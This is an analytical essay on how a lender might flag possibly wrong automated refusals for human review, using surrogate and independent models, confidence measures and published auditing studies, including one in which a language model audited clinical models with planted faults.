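The surrogate and the independent model give her nearly the same score. The primary model's general pattern, as far as the surrogate captures it, is therefore close to what the repayment records support, and most of her shortfall comes from something the surrogate doesn't reproduce. If the surrogate had also scored her at 0.62, the whole 0.72 shortfall would lie in the readable part, and a reviewer could look up which terms were responsible. If instead the independent model had scored her at 0.62 and only the surrogate at 0.74, the obvious explanation would be that the surrogate was a bad copy of the primary model.

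The two explainable models are not fully independent, so their agreement supports her case less than two independent results would. If both are additive models, they miss the same interactions, so both may overrate the same applicants while the primary model is right. Both also use the same file. The independent model learned from borrowers whom the lender approved, so its 0.77 for someone the lender refused is partly an extrapolation.

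### How large a gap deserves a flag?

Whether 0.56 is a large gap depends on how large the gap between the surrogate and the model usually is. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* measured this for models that predict outcomes after a stroke. When the model under audit used boosted trees, the average absolute gap was 0.209 for an analyst's surrogate and 0.141 for the longer surrogates that a language model wrote. Lending models may differ, but as an illustration, a gap of 0.209 amounts to about five percentage points for someone scoring around 0.62.

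The lender also has to consider how many cases its reviewers can take. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to turn a workload into a cut-off, by setting it at a percentile of cases kept out of training. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a week and its reviewers can examine 20, the cut-off should flag no more than 2% of refusals.

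1. Take past refusals that played no part in training, and score them with both models.
2. For each one, subtract the primary model's log-odds from the surrogate's.
3. Sort the results and find the value that only the top 2% exceed.
4. Flag each new refusal whose gap is larger than that value.

If the gaps followed a normal distribution around zero with an average size of 0.209, the cut-off would be about 0.54, just below our applicant's gap of 0.56. With the more faithful surrogate, the cut-off would fall to about 0.36, and ordinary error would produce a gap as large as hers in fewer than one refusal in 1,000. Real gaps probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, which is a reason to sort actual cases rather than rely on the formula.

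The lender should add a condition that the surrogate's score be at least 0.70. Otherwise reviewers will see cases where the two models' scores differ but the surrogate's score is still too low to change the decision. Dropping those cases lets the lender use a lower cut-off for the gap between the scores.

A cut-off that depends only on capacity produces about 20 flags a week whether the primary model is excellent or terrible, because some refusals always have the largest gaps. A lender could therefore also set a minimum gap, based on the surrogate's usual error, and leave reviewers with spare time in weeks when few gaps exceed it. If many more than usual exceed it, the primary model or the mix of applicants has probably changed, and somebody should look into that before reviewing individual cases.

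The comparison with the independent model needs its own cut-off. Nobody trained that model to match the primary model, so the two will usually differ by more, and 0.72 might be ordinary. The lender can find out by repeating the four steps. Suppose the new cut-off is 0.65.

### Writing the flag down

Most writers on contestability assume that a person brings the challenge. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* allows another automated system to bring it, provided that the system gives grounds, as a person would have to. A difference between the two models' scores is weak grounds for a challenge. The surrogate's reasons aren't enough either, because they explain its own score of 0.74, and the reviewer wants to know why the primary model gave 0.62.

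The lender can look for the reason by changing one entry in her file at a time and rerunning both models. Suppose her file shows two changes of address in the past year, and without them the gap shrinks from 0.56 to 0.08. The flag could then read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused: primary model 0.62, approval at 0.70 |
| Surrogate | 0.74, would approve. Gap 0.56, cut-off 0.54 |
| Independent model | 0.77, would approve. Gap 0.72, cut-off 0.65 |
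| Source of the gap | Falls to 0.08 without the two recent changes of address |
| Main points in her favour | Low credit use, six years with one employer (both explainable models) |
| For the reviewer | Are the address changes recorded correctly, and do they bear on repayment in her case? |

The entry for points in her favour is included because an explanation of the refusal alone tends to persuade readers that the refusal was right. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), people tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Showing them a conflicting model's prediction and explanation reduced their over-reliance on the first model without lowering their overall accuracy.

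### Distill-and-Compare

The best-known comparison of a surrogate with a model of real outcomes is *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), which predates most of this literature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues audited four risk scores that they could not query. For each score, they had only a set of people's features, scores and later outcomes. They trained a surrogate (the "mimic model") on the scores and an independent explainable model (the "outcome model") on the outcomes.

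Both were additive models, trained on the same people with the same features. This matters because the curves of two such models can simply be subtracted, whereas nobody has an obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. For feature $i$ the difference is

$$d_i(x_i) = s_i(x_i) - o_i(x_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the mimic's curve and $o_i$ the outcome model's. A positive value means that the score assigns more risk to that feature than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues retrained both models on many different splits of the data to get a 95% confidence interval for each difference, so as not to mistake noise for a finding. They also had to put the scores and the outcomes on one scale first. In the Chicago Police Department's score for involvement in shootings, actual risk hardly rose with the score up to about 350 and then climbed steeply. Without a correction, some of the "disagreement"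 would have come from the units.

The method was tested on two scores whose contents were partly known. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three circumstances. The mimic recovered those weights and gave zero weight to everything else. For the Chicago score, the police had released 16 features and said they used only eight. The mimic's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex.

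For COMPAS, a proprietary score that US criminal justice agencies use to predict reoffending, the mimic and outcome models matched closely on the number of prior offences but differed on race, sex and age. The mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans and women, and less to white people, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whom the outcome model put among the riskiest.

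These differences are hard to interpret because the mimic copied COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked something COMPAS used, and tested for it. If an important feature is missing, the mimic and the outcome model should be wrong about the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Some of the disagreements also appeared among people between 18 and 20, who made up only 3% of the data. Tan and colleagues also note that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination, in which case the outcome model is a poor standard for judging the score.

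The fourth audit, of the online loan company Lending Club, is the closest to our lender's case. The company published its ratings alongside its borrowers' defaults. Having a mortgage was associated with a higher risk of default for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, but this pattern was much weaker in the mimic than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its score with a lag. An applicant refused because of an outdated score would have a decent argument against the decision, but she could not have found it in her own file.

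Distill-and-Compare audits a whole model, but the same arithmetic works for one person. The differences for that person's features, plus the difference between the two models' starting values, add up to the surrogate's score minus the independent model's. For our applicant, that is the 0.16 in the earlier equation. The primary model departs from the repayment records by 0.72, and the method would miss most of this because the surrogate did not reproduce it. A lender that can query its own primary model should also compare it directly with the independent model.

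More recent work merges the two models. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, object that a surrogate is fitted to the model it copies and not to the outcome. Their method, PRiSM, extracts a curve for each feature and each pair of features from the existing model, then uses real outcomes to decide which curves to keep and how to weight them. They converted five models of one-year mortality after a heart transplant, using records of 50,356 patients, and all five converted models met their test of keeping at least 90% of the original's ability, beyond chance, to rank patients by risk. The discarded curves could help with flagging, because a discarded curve might be an effect that the original model uses without support from the data, though it might also just duplicate another curve. PRiSM doesn't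 aim to reproduce individual scores, so a gap between its output and the original's doesn't measure fidelity or error.

### When the surrogate shows a bad reason

The primary model refuses a second applicant with a score of 0.64, and the surrogate scores him at 0.63. But the surrogate subtracts 0.40 from his log-odds because of his postcode, and the lender's policy forbids scoring by neighbourhood. Without that term, the surrogate would score him at 0.72 and approve him, so the system flags the refusal. This works only because the surrogate closely reproduces the primary model's score. The surrogate would have approved our first applicant, so its terms can't show why the primary model refused her.

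Somebody has to write down in advance which reasons are forbidden. Aler Tubella and colleagues note that an explanation exposes a system's logic without showing whether the system broke a rule. They propose that operators turn the law and their own policies into conditions a computer can check. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated fares rose by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. "Do not exploit the bankruptcy" is too vague to check, but a program can verify that the cheaper seats sold out before the more expensive ones went on sale. They expect that checking every decision could be slow and resource-intensive, and suggest that checking only the contested ones may take fewer resources. Reading a postcode term off a surrogate takes almost no effort, so a lender has less excuse for not checking every decision.

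A reason can also be legal and still make no sense. The stroke study in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* deliberately planted such faults in 24 models. Some models had a step that added or subtracted 1.0 in log-odds once a patient passed an arbitrary age or blood pressure. Others had a reversed effect, so that drowsiness after a stroke lowered the predicted risk of death. The rest underestimated risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a further condition. A close surrogate copies the fault, so the two models will not disagree about the affected patients. A person has to spot the fault among the surrogate's terms, or a program has to search for it. The study's program accepted a reported step if the model's average output jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point. For our lender, a drop of that size would take an applicant from 0.70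 to 0.645. A surrogate tree consists entirely of steps, though, so the lender should confirm any suspicious step on the primary model before flagging anyone because of it.

Discrimination is harder to see, because a primary model can discriminate without race or sex as an input. For example, it can reproduce much of the effect of race from postcode and income. Tan and colleagues therefore give the surrogate the protected features even when the primary model lacks them. They take a flat curve for race in the surrogate as a sign that the primary model is not biased by race, while a curve that is not flat shows where to look for bias.

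Lenders and colleagues' system, IFAC, also checks the individual. It first extracts readable rules from the classifier's predictions. In their illustration, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with one. IFAC then checks each person who fits such a rule. It finds the most similar people in a favoured reference group, such as white men, and the most similar people outside it, and compares the share of each set with good outcomes. If the difference exceeds a set limit, IFAC counts the prediction as unfair. It sends the prediction to a human reviewer with the rule and the comparison, unless the classifier was unsure. In that case, IFAC reverses the prediction itself, on the assumption that it was probably wrong. This saves reviewers time, but it also means they never see those cases.

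All these flags depend on the surrogate giving the right reasons, but different surrogates of the same model can give different reasons. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisited an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by The Markup, a news organisation, and found that SHAP's ranking of the features by importance changed with the choice of surrogate. The lender can guard against this with fairly little work by fitting several surrogates and flagging only the reasons they share, or by changing the second applicant's postcode and rerunning the primary model.

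### Two simpler methods

A lender could skip the second model and pass the least certain cases to a person. This idea, called abstention or selective classification, dates to the 1970s, according to Lenders and colleagues. The operator sets a cut-off on a measure of the model's confidence, and the share of cases the model still decides is called its coverage. For our lender, the natural measure of confidence is distance from 0.70.

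Flagging by closeness to the threshold would not have helped our applicant. If the 20 refusals nearest the threshold in her week all scored above 0.69, her 0.62 would not be flagged. Somebody at 0.695 would be flagged even if all three models agreed about him, and the only reason given would be that his score was close. If he scored 0.695 because files like his don't predict repayment very well, a reviewer with the same file can't predict it either. But flagging by closeness covers the cases that a surrogate handles worst, and running both takes almost no extra work. Lenders et al. cite a finding that abstention can raise overall accuracy and still leave some demographic groups worse off, so the lender should check who gets flagged.

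Distance from the threshold is also a crude measure of confidence, because another equally good model might have given the applicant a different score. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, train several equally accurate models and average their scores. From the distance between that average and the threshold, they subtract the amount the models' scores typically move when the input changes slightly. If our applicant's average over five models was 0.64, which is 0.06 from the threshold, and small changes to her file moved the scores by 0.04, the result would be 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. A lender with a cut-off of 0.03 would send her to a reviewer. In their experiments, this method let fewer errors through than checking a single model did, with a moderate rise in referrals. They stress that the models can all agree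 on a wrong decision.

Learning to defer takes the reviewer's ability into account. The operator trains a rule that sends a case to a person when the person is likely to do better, by enough to be worth the cost:

$$\Pr(\text{reviewer wrong} \mid x) + c < \Pr(\text{model wrong} \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a review, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If the model is wrong about applicants like her 30% of the time, a reviewer is wrong 15% of the time and $c$ is 0.10, the left side is 0.25 and the case goes to the reviewer. A gap between models or a low confidence score doesn't show whether the reviewer would do better. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) similarly routes cases, but between readable linear models and a black box. The linear models decide the cases in which one class wins by a clear margin, and the black box decides the rest, though a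 lender could send those to a person instead.

Learning to defer is difficult because the lender lacks the data. To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, it needs cases that reviewers decided and whose outcomes it knows, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to build up a record of refusals that reviewers reversed and whether those applicants repaid. Flags from a second model could start that record, but reviewers would then see only unusual cases, so the lender would also need to have them review some randomly chosen refusals.

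## How often does a flag point to a real error?

In an invented example, the lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 800 of them wrongly. A rule flags 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. That is 480 of the 800 wrong refusals and 920 of the 9,200 right ones, so 34% of the 1,400 flags point to a real error. The rule misses the other 320 errors. Banerjee and colleagues call unnecessary reviews (920 here) an audit cost and missed errors (320 here) an audit risk.

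The rule is six times as likely to flag a wrong refusal as a right one, so 34% may seem low. But right refusals outnumber wrong ones by more than 11 to one, and 10% of a large group can easily exceed 60% of a small one. If errors are rarer, the share gets worse:

| Wrong refusals in 10,000 | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
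| 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% | 800 |
| 800 | 480 | 920 | 34% | 320 |
| 200 | 120 | 980 | 11% | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 995 | 3% | 20 |

If $e$ is the share of refusals that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong refusals that the rule flags, and $f$ the share of right refusals that it flags, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,e}{s\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

The lender can change $s$ and $f$ by moving the cut-off, but $e$ depends on the primary model. If the lender improves the primary model, lowering $e$, while $s$ and $f$ stay the same, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

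A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The lender's reviewers can examine 2% of refusals, or 200 out of 10,000. Even if all 200 flags were right, 600 of the 800 wrong refusals would go unreviewed.

In these figures, a refusal counts as wrong only if the applicant's true probability of repaying was at least 0.70. If refusing anyone who would have repaid also counted as wrong, more than half of randomly chosen refusals just below the threshold would count as errors. So a hit rate means little without the hit rate for randomly chosen refusals to compare it with.

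### An audit with planted faults

An auditor's accuracy is easier to measure when researchers plant the errors themselves, as they did in the stroke study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries, using four kinds of model for each of two outcomes. They then made three copies of each model and planted one fault in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

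GPT-6 Astra, a large language model made by OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but not the models' internals. The prompt named the three kinds of fault described earlier (steps, reversed effects and badly predicted subgroups) without mentioning that anyone had planted them. The researchers fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run.

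The language model wrote long but close-fitting surrogates, with a mean R-squared of 0.976. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on any one model always agreed, so this amounts to finding the fault in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The fault it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted fault was the first problem on the list.

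The rest of the list was less reliable. Across all runs, the language model reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the audited model. The researchers expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did. The check asked whether the reported effect was present in the model's average behaviour and amounted to at least 0.25 in log-odds. After seeing the results, the researchers sorted the failures into three groups:

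| Result | Reports | Share of 1,089 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The false-alarm rate is about 15% if a report only has to describe the model's behavior correctly, and 60% if the effect must be large and general enough to pass the original check. The second figure seems more relevant to an operator with few reviewers, although the 0.25 limit was somewhat arbitrary. The groups in the table also depend on limits that the researchers chose after seeing the data.

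The clean models better show what happens when little is wrong. Runs on them produced more reported problems than runs on the flawed models (17.3 on average against 10.0), and 21 of the 24 runs produced at least one. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 runs and was not in the model at all in 11. Three-quarters of the models in this study had a planted fault. If only 10 in 100 had one, an auditor with the same record would report problems in nearly all of those 10 and in about 79 of the other 90, so the fact that it reported a problem would be almost no evidence of a serious fault.

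The researchers also wrote an ordinary program to do the same job. It found all 24 planted faults, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers knew which three kinds of fault to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure faults the same way the check does. Still, a lender often knows which faults it is worried about, and then a short program may be enough. The study doesn't show how well either method finds a kind of fault that nobody has named in advance.

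The language model also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. A surrogate that accurately describes a model also reproduces the noise the model learned, so a surprising term in the surrogate is weak evidence about real people.

All of this tests whether an auditor can find faults in models, which is different from finding errors in individual decisions. Suppose the lender's model has a fault that lowers the log-odds of repayment by 1.0 for some group. Because of the fault, the lender refuses members of the group who would otherwise have scored between 0.70 and about 0.86. It still approves those above that range, and it would have refused those below it anyway. A model without such a fault can also refuse the wrong person,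 for example because her file is inaccurate.

### Does a second model beat the primary model's own confidence?

Researchers study individual errors using cases whose outcomes are already known. A model predicts each outcome, and the researchers test whether a score ranks wrong predictions as more suspicious than right ones. They usually report the AUC, with wrong predictions as the positive class.

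The obvious baseline for a second model is the primary model's own confidence (for our lender, distance from 0.70), because it takes no extra work to obtain. For a neural network, this is usually the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, called softmax confidence.

One of the more successful alternatives is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced. It compares a prediction with the outcomes of similar past cases:

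$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class that the model did not predict}}{\text{distance to the class that the model predicted}}$$

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant because it predicts she is likely to default. The nearest past borrower who repaid is at a distance of 2 from her, and the nearest who defaulted is at a distance of 5. Her trust score is 2/5, or 0.4, which is low, so the refusal deserves suspicion. The full method first removes outliers from each class, so that one odd borrower doesn't determine the result. The method is in effect a second model trained on real outcomes, and it is fairly readable because a reviewer can look up the borrowers it used.

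Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score picked out wrong predictions more precisely than the models' own confidence scores on five small standard datasets. They tested neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to be more accurate. On images it was small or absent, and they describe the result on the hardest image dataset as essentially negative. A loan file with a dozen columns is more like the small datasets than an image, which is somewhat encouraging for the lender.

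Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a low trust score means the model's prediction differs from that of the best possible classifier. They point out that the model's prediction may still be correct, because even the best classifier is wrong about some people. A low trust score is therefore evidence that a refusal was epistemically incorrect in the sense used earlier, which it can be even if the applicant would have defaulted.

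Later work on tabular data gives some further support. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) tested scores based on which cases a random forest treats as similar. Across 72 datasets, these scores did better on average than the difference between the forest's predicted probabilities. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) used disagreement between models to decide which laboratory experiments to skip. Skipping 20% of them this way gave the rest a success rate 10.7% better than skipping the ones with the lowest confidence. This result came from one biological dataset, so it may not carry over to loans.

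The results for images are mostly negative. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared the common methods across a range of realistic failures and found that none beat softmax confidence overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the same for medical images, although softmax confidence did reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset.

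In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) help explain why confidence is hard to beat. They altered each image slightly, such as by rotating it two degrees, and measured how much the prediction changed. In their main comparison, this measure had an AUC of 0.819 for detecting errors, against 0.876 for confidence, and took at least eight times as much computing. A prediction flips when it was already close to the decision boundary, and the confidence score contains that information. The check can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same confidence react differently to the changes, and on ordinary images they hardly did. Averaging five versions of a model's final layer barely helped either (0.854 against 0.851 for one).

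The exceptions were images where something had distorted the confidence score itself. When Kalita and Singh altered images to fool the model, their check separated altered images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. The check also helped on noisy images, but that gain did not carry over to other kinds of change. A lender may therefore not see a similar benefit if the economy changes after it trains its model.

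A copy of the primary model has the same difficulty, and a surrogate is a kind of copy. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that stored its numbers less precisely. Disagreement between the two predicted errors about as well as the original model's own uncertainty did. With a very rough copy, the AUC for one measure of disagreement fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The rough copy gave nearly random answers, so it disagreed most with the original when the original was most confident, and confident answers are more often right. A bad surrogate could mislead the lender in the same way. If it pulls every score towards the average, the largest gaps will be for the refused applicants with the lowest primary-model scores. Requiring a surrogate score of at least 0.70 removes many of these cases.

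*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) tested an explainable surrogate on small medical datasets and found that the black box had misclassified most of the cases about which the surrogate was most uncertain. This is promising, but the black box's own confidence may also have been low on those cases, and could then have been used to find them without a surrogate.

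The best argument for a second model is that it can catch errors the primary model makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own output can show how confident it is but not whether that confidence is justified. Such errors can be common. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), 17% to 23% of decisions in two of the tasks were wrong but stayed the same when the researchers reworded the input. Checks for instability can't find these errors, but a second model can if it doesn't make the same mistake.

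Two models that learn from the same data and read the same file probably share many mistakes, so giving the second model different information may help more. *The record is part of the task* (2026) compared a model's readings of two separate records of the same incident. The readings disagreed in 11.3% of cases. Reviewing those cases caught more errors than reviewing an equal number of the least confident predictions, at every review budget from 1% to 30%, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. They also examined 168 apparent errors in maintenance records and attributed only 35 to the model. In 126, the technician's written account didn't match the record that the label came from. A lender might similarly compare the application form with bank statements, which could catch the missed payment that belongs to someone else.

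On this evidence, reviewing the refusals where a surrogate disagrees with the primary model will probably not uncover many more wrong refusals than reviewing those closest to the threshold, though the surrogate can flag different ones and give a reason for each. An independent model is more likely to improve on the threshold method, especially if the dataset is a small table or the model uses information that the primary model lacks. But none of these experiments ran a surrogate alongside a lender's model and counted wrong refusals.

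### Five second models and a brain scan

Sometimes the primary model's confidence isn't available. A hospital that buys software to detect bleeding in the brain may receive only a yes or no for each scan. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models for the same task and compared them with a commercial product on 2,919 scans.

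| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If any disagreement counts as a flag, 454 of the 1,302 flags (35%) pointed to a real error. The flags caught 77% of the product's errors, but they were also raised on 36% of its correct answers. The 138 errors that all five models missed were mostly very small bleeds or other features that closely resembled bleeding.

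The product was wrong on 20% of these scans. If it had been wrong on only 2%, and the flags had been just as good at telling errors from correct results, about 4% of the flags would have pointed to an error.

Fang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, but it also works less well when fewer patients have a bleed. For scans that the product called clear, they would warn the radiologist only if all five models disagreed with that result. When 30% of patients had a bleed, the rule would have improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. When 5% had one, the improvement fell to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error.

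### The refused never get to repay

Fang and colleagues could count the product's errors because a radiologist can read a scan whatever the software concluded. Our lender can't count its errors among the people it refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) explains that if a decision rule reveals outcomes only for the people it accepts, it will bias any evaluation that relies on those outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other areas with the same problem, including hiring, child welfare and medical testing.

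The lender can measure how often it wrongly approves people, because those borrowers default. It can't measure $e$, the share of its refusals that are wrong, or the share of its flags that are right. Testing the flags on approved borrowers doesn't solve this, because a rule that is good at finding wrong approvals may be poor at finding wrong refusals.

The lender learns whether flagged applicants repay only when reviewers reverse their refusals. Suppose reviewers examine 1,400 flagged refusals and approve 300 of those applicants, and 270 of them repay. The reviewers presumably chose the strongest cases, so the lender can't assume the same 90% repayment rate for the other 1,100. The share of all flagged applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere from 19% (270 of 1,400) to 98% (1,370 of 1,400).

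Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, which found that the assumption behind this practice holds only under narrow conditions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) sets out when such estimates are reasonable. If acceptance depended only on information in the file, accepted and refused people with identical files would repay at the same rate. The lender could then use accepted applicants' records to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, provided it had accepted some people with similar files. A lender with a strict threshold of 0.70 has no repayment records for applicants who scored 0.62, because it accepted none of them.

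If acceptance also depended on something missing from the data, the estimates can be wrong even where the two groups overlap. For example, lenders sometimes refuse people with a County Court Judgment (a court order over an unpaid debt in England and Wales) despite a good score. If the data doesn't include the judgment, the accepted people will look just like the refused ones but repay more often. An independent model trained on the accepted people will then overestimate how often the refused people would repay, so it will raise too many flags. A test that relies on the same data will overstate how many of those flags are correct.

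The lender could test the flags most directly by approving a random sample of flagged refusals and checking whether at least 70% repay. One repaid loan doesn't show that a refusal was wrong, because many correctly refused applicants would repay too. If 77 of 100 loans are repaid, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 85%, so the lender still couldn't rule out that the refusals were right on average. With 400 loans and the same repayment rate, the interval narrows to about 73% to 81%, but the lender has to absorb 92 defaults. To estimate how many errors the flags miss, the lender would also need to approve a random sample of unflagged refusals.

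Wrong refusals are easier to identify in benefits decisions, because whether a claimant met the legal conditions when she applied depends on facts that already exist. An agency could fully investigate a random sample of refusals and count the wrong ones. An employer has much the same problem as the lender, because it never finds out how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

### Results from systems in use

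The studies above all used stored data or staged tests. None covers a lender, employer or benefits agency that ran a second model alongside its live decisions and counted how many flags were right, though some operators may have done this. The hit rates from these experiments are therefore not forecasts of what a working system would achieve.

Even when people use disagreement to direct reviewers, they may not measure whether it works. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) used two model configurations to find passages on insurers' websites that a person should check. It treats the number of disagreements as a measure of workload and gives no error rate, because there were no human judgements to compare the disagreements with. It also warns against closing a case just because the two configurations agree.

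Radiology has an advantage over lending because doctors can check the answers, but regular monitoring is still limited. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI tools because many of their projects were still in early validation. Those who had evaluated a tool often did so by manually comparing its past results with radiologists' reports.

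## Is a flag enough to overturn a decision?

In the lender's example, 34% of flags pointed to a wrong refusal. That is a good reason to review a flagged case, but a lender that reversed every flagged refusal would be wrong about two times in three. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish the triggering standard for reviewing a decision from the overturn standard for reversing it. Their account of contestability uses the triggering standard, which a person meets by showing a serious possibility of error.

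A lender can use its approval rule as the standard for overturning a refusal. It should reverse the refusal if, on everything it now knows, the applicant's probability of repaying is at least 0.70. For our flagged applicant, the primary model estimated that probability at 0.62 and the independent model at 0.77. If the lender trusts both models equally and averages the probabilities, the result is 0.695 and the refusal stands. If it averages the log-odds instead, the result is just over 0.70 and she gets the loan. The decision shouldn't depend on which averaging method an analyst chooses, so the reviewer needs more evidence than the two scores.

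### When an explanation defies common sense

A flag also comes with reasons, and a sufficiently bad one might justify overturning the decision. Suppose an explanation shows that our applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. Most people would expect the opposite and suspect the model. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) observed that people usually judge explanations this way, relying on intuition, without acknowledging it, to decide from how a model works whether it works properly. Selbst and Barocas found this unsatisfying, because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. They also wanted explanations of how developers built the model.

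Freiesleben and colleagues trace to that article the view that an explanation gives a person grounds for a challenge when it conflicts with a sound intuition. They test the view generously, by assuming that the intuition is correct and asking what follows about her case. They consider three intuitions, each with a type of explanation that can reveal a conflict:

- People with nearly identical files should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can show a nearly identical file that the model would have approved.
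- A change for the better should not lower a person's score. LIME's coefficients show the direction in which each feature moves the score near her file.
- Certain facts are enough to justify a decision. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, finds a rule such that the model's decision almost never changes among similar files that satisfy it.

All three intuitions can fail. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and a very high salary doesn't justify a loan to someone with enormous debts. But even when the intuitions hold, Freiesleben and colleagues argue, the conflicts establish only the two lowest of four levels of error:

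| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic | Her true features warranted approval | Incorrect inputs, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision is wrong for some file close to hers | Conflict with a counterfactual or an Anchor |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is wrong for some file close to hers | Conflict with LIME |

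The researchers illustrate the conflicts with a public German credit dataset. A decision tree refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME confirmed that larger requests raised the score. This was the most striking case among the refused applicants, and the researchers had deliberately let the tree grow too complex. Its decisions were correct for about 68% of applicants, compared with about 70% if it had approved everybody.

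### One theorem and its counterexample

The result about counterfactuals has a short proof. Suppose two people have nearly identical files and the right decision is the same for both, but the model approves one and refuses the other. The model is then wrong about exactly one of them, but we can't tell which from the conflicting decisions alone.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case where the refused person has no complaint. Each applicant has one feature, $x$, which is also the true probability of repayment, and the lender approves at 0.50. Its model scores people correctly in rank order up to the middle of the range and then goes into reverse:

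$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5, \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first two rows below follow their example, except that the neighbour is at 0.26 instead of 0.25, because 0.25 falls exactly on the model's cut-off. The other two rows use the same model.

| Applicant | True probability | Model's score | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
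| Ana's neighbour | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| Ben | 0.76 | 0.48 | Refuse | Approve |
| Ben's neighbour | 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |

Ana and Ben can each point to an almost identical applicant who would get the loan. Ben should have got his, but in Ana's case the model's mistake is approving the other applicant, so the consistent remedy would be to refuse that applicant too.

Freiesleben and colleagues call an error somewhere nearby a very weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere. That seems too harsh here, because if the intuition holds, one of two particular decisions is wrong. With nothing else to go on, the chance that Ana's is the wrong one is about even, compared with 8% for an ordinary refusal in the lender's example, and that easily justifies a review. It is harder to know that the intuition holds. Even a perfect model correctly refuses people just below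 the threshold and correctly approves near-identical people just above it. To rule this out, Ana would have to know that the right decision is the same for her and her neighbour, which is close to knowing the right decision for herself.

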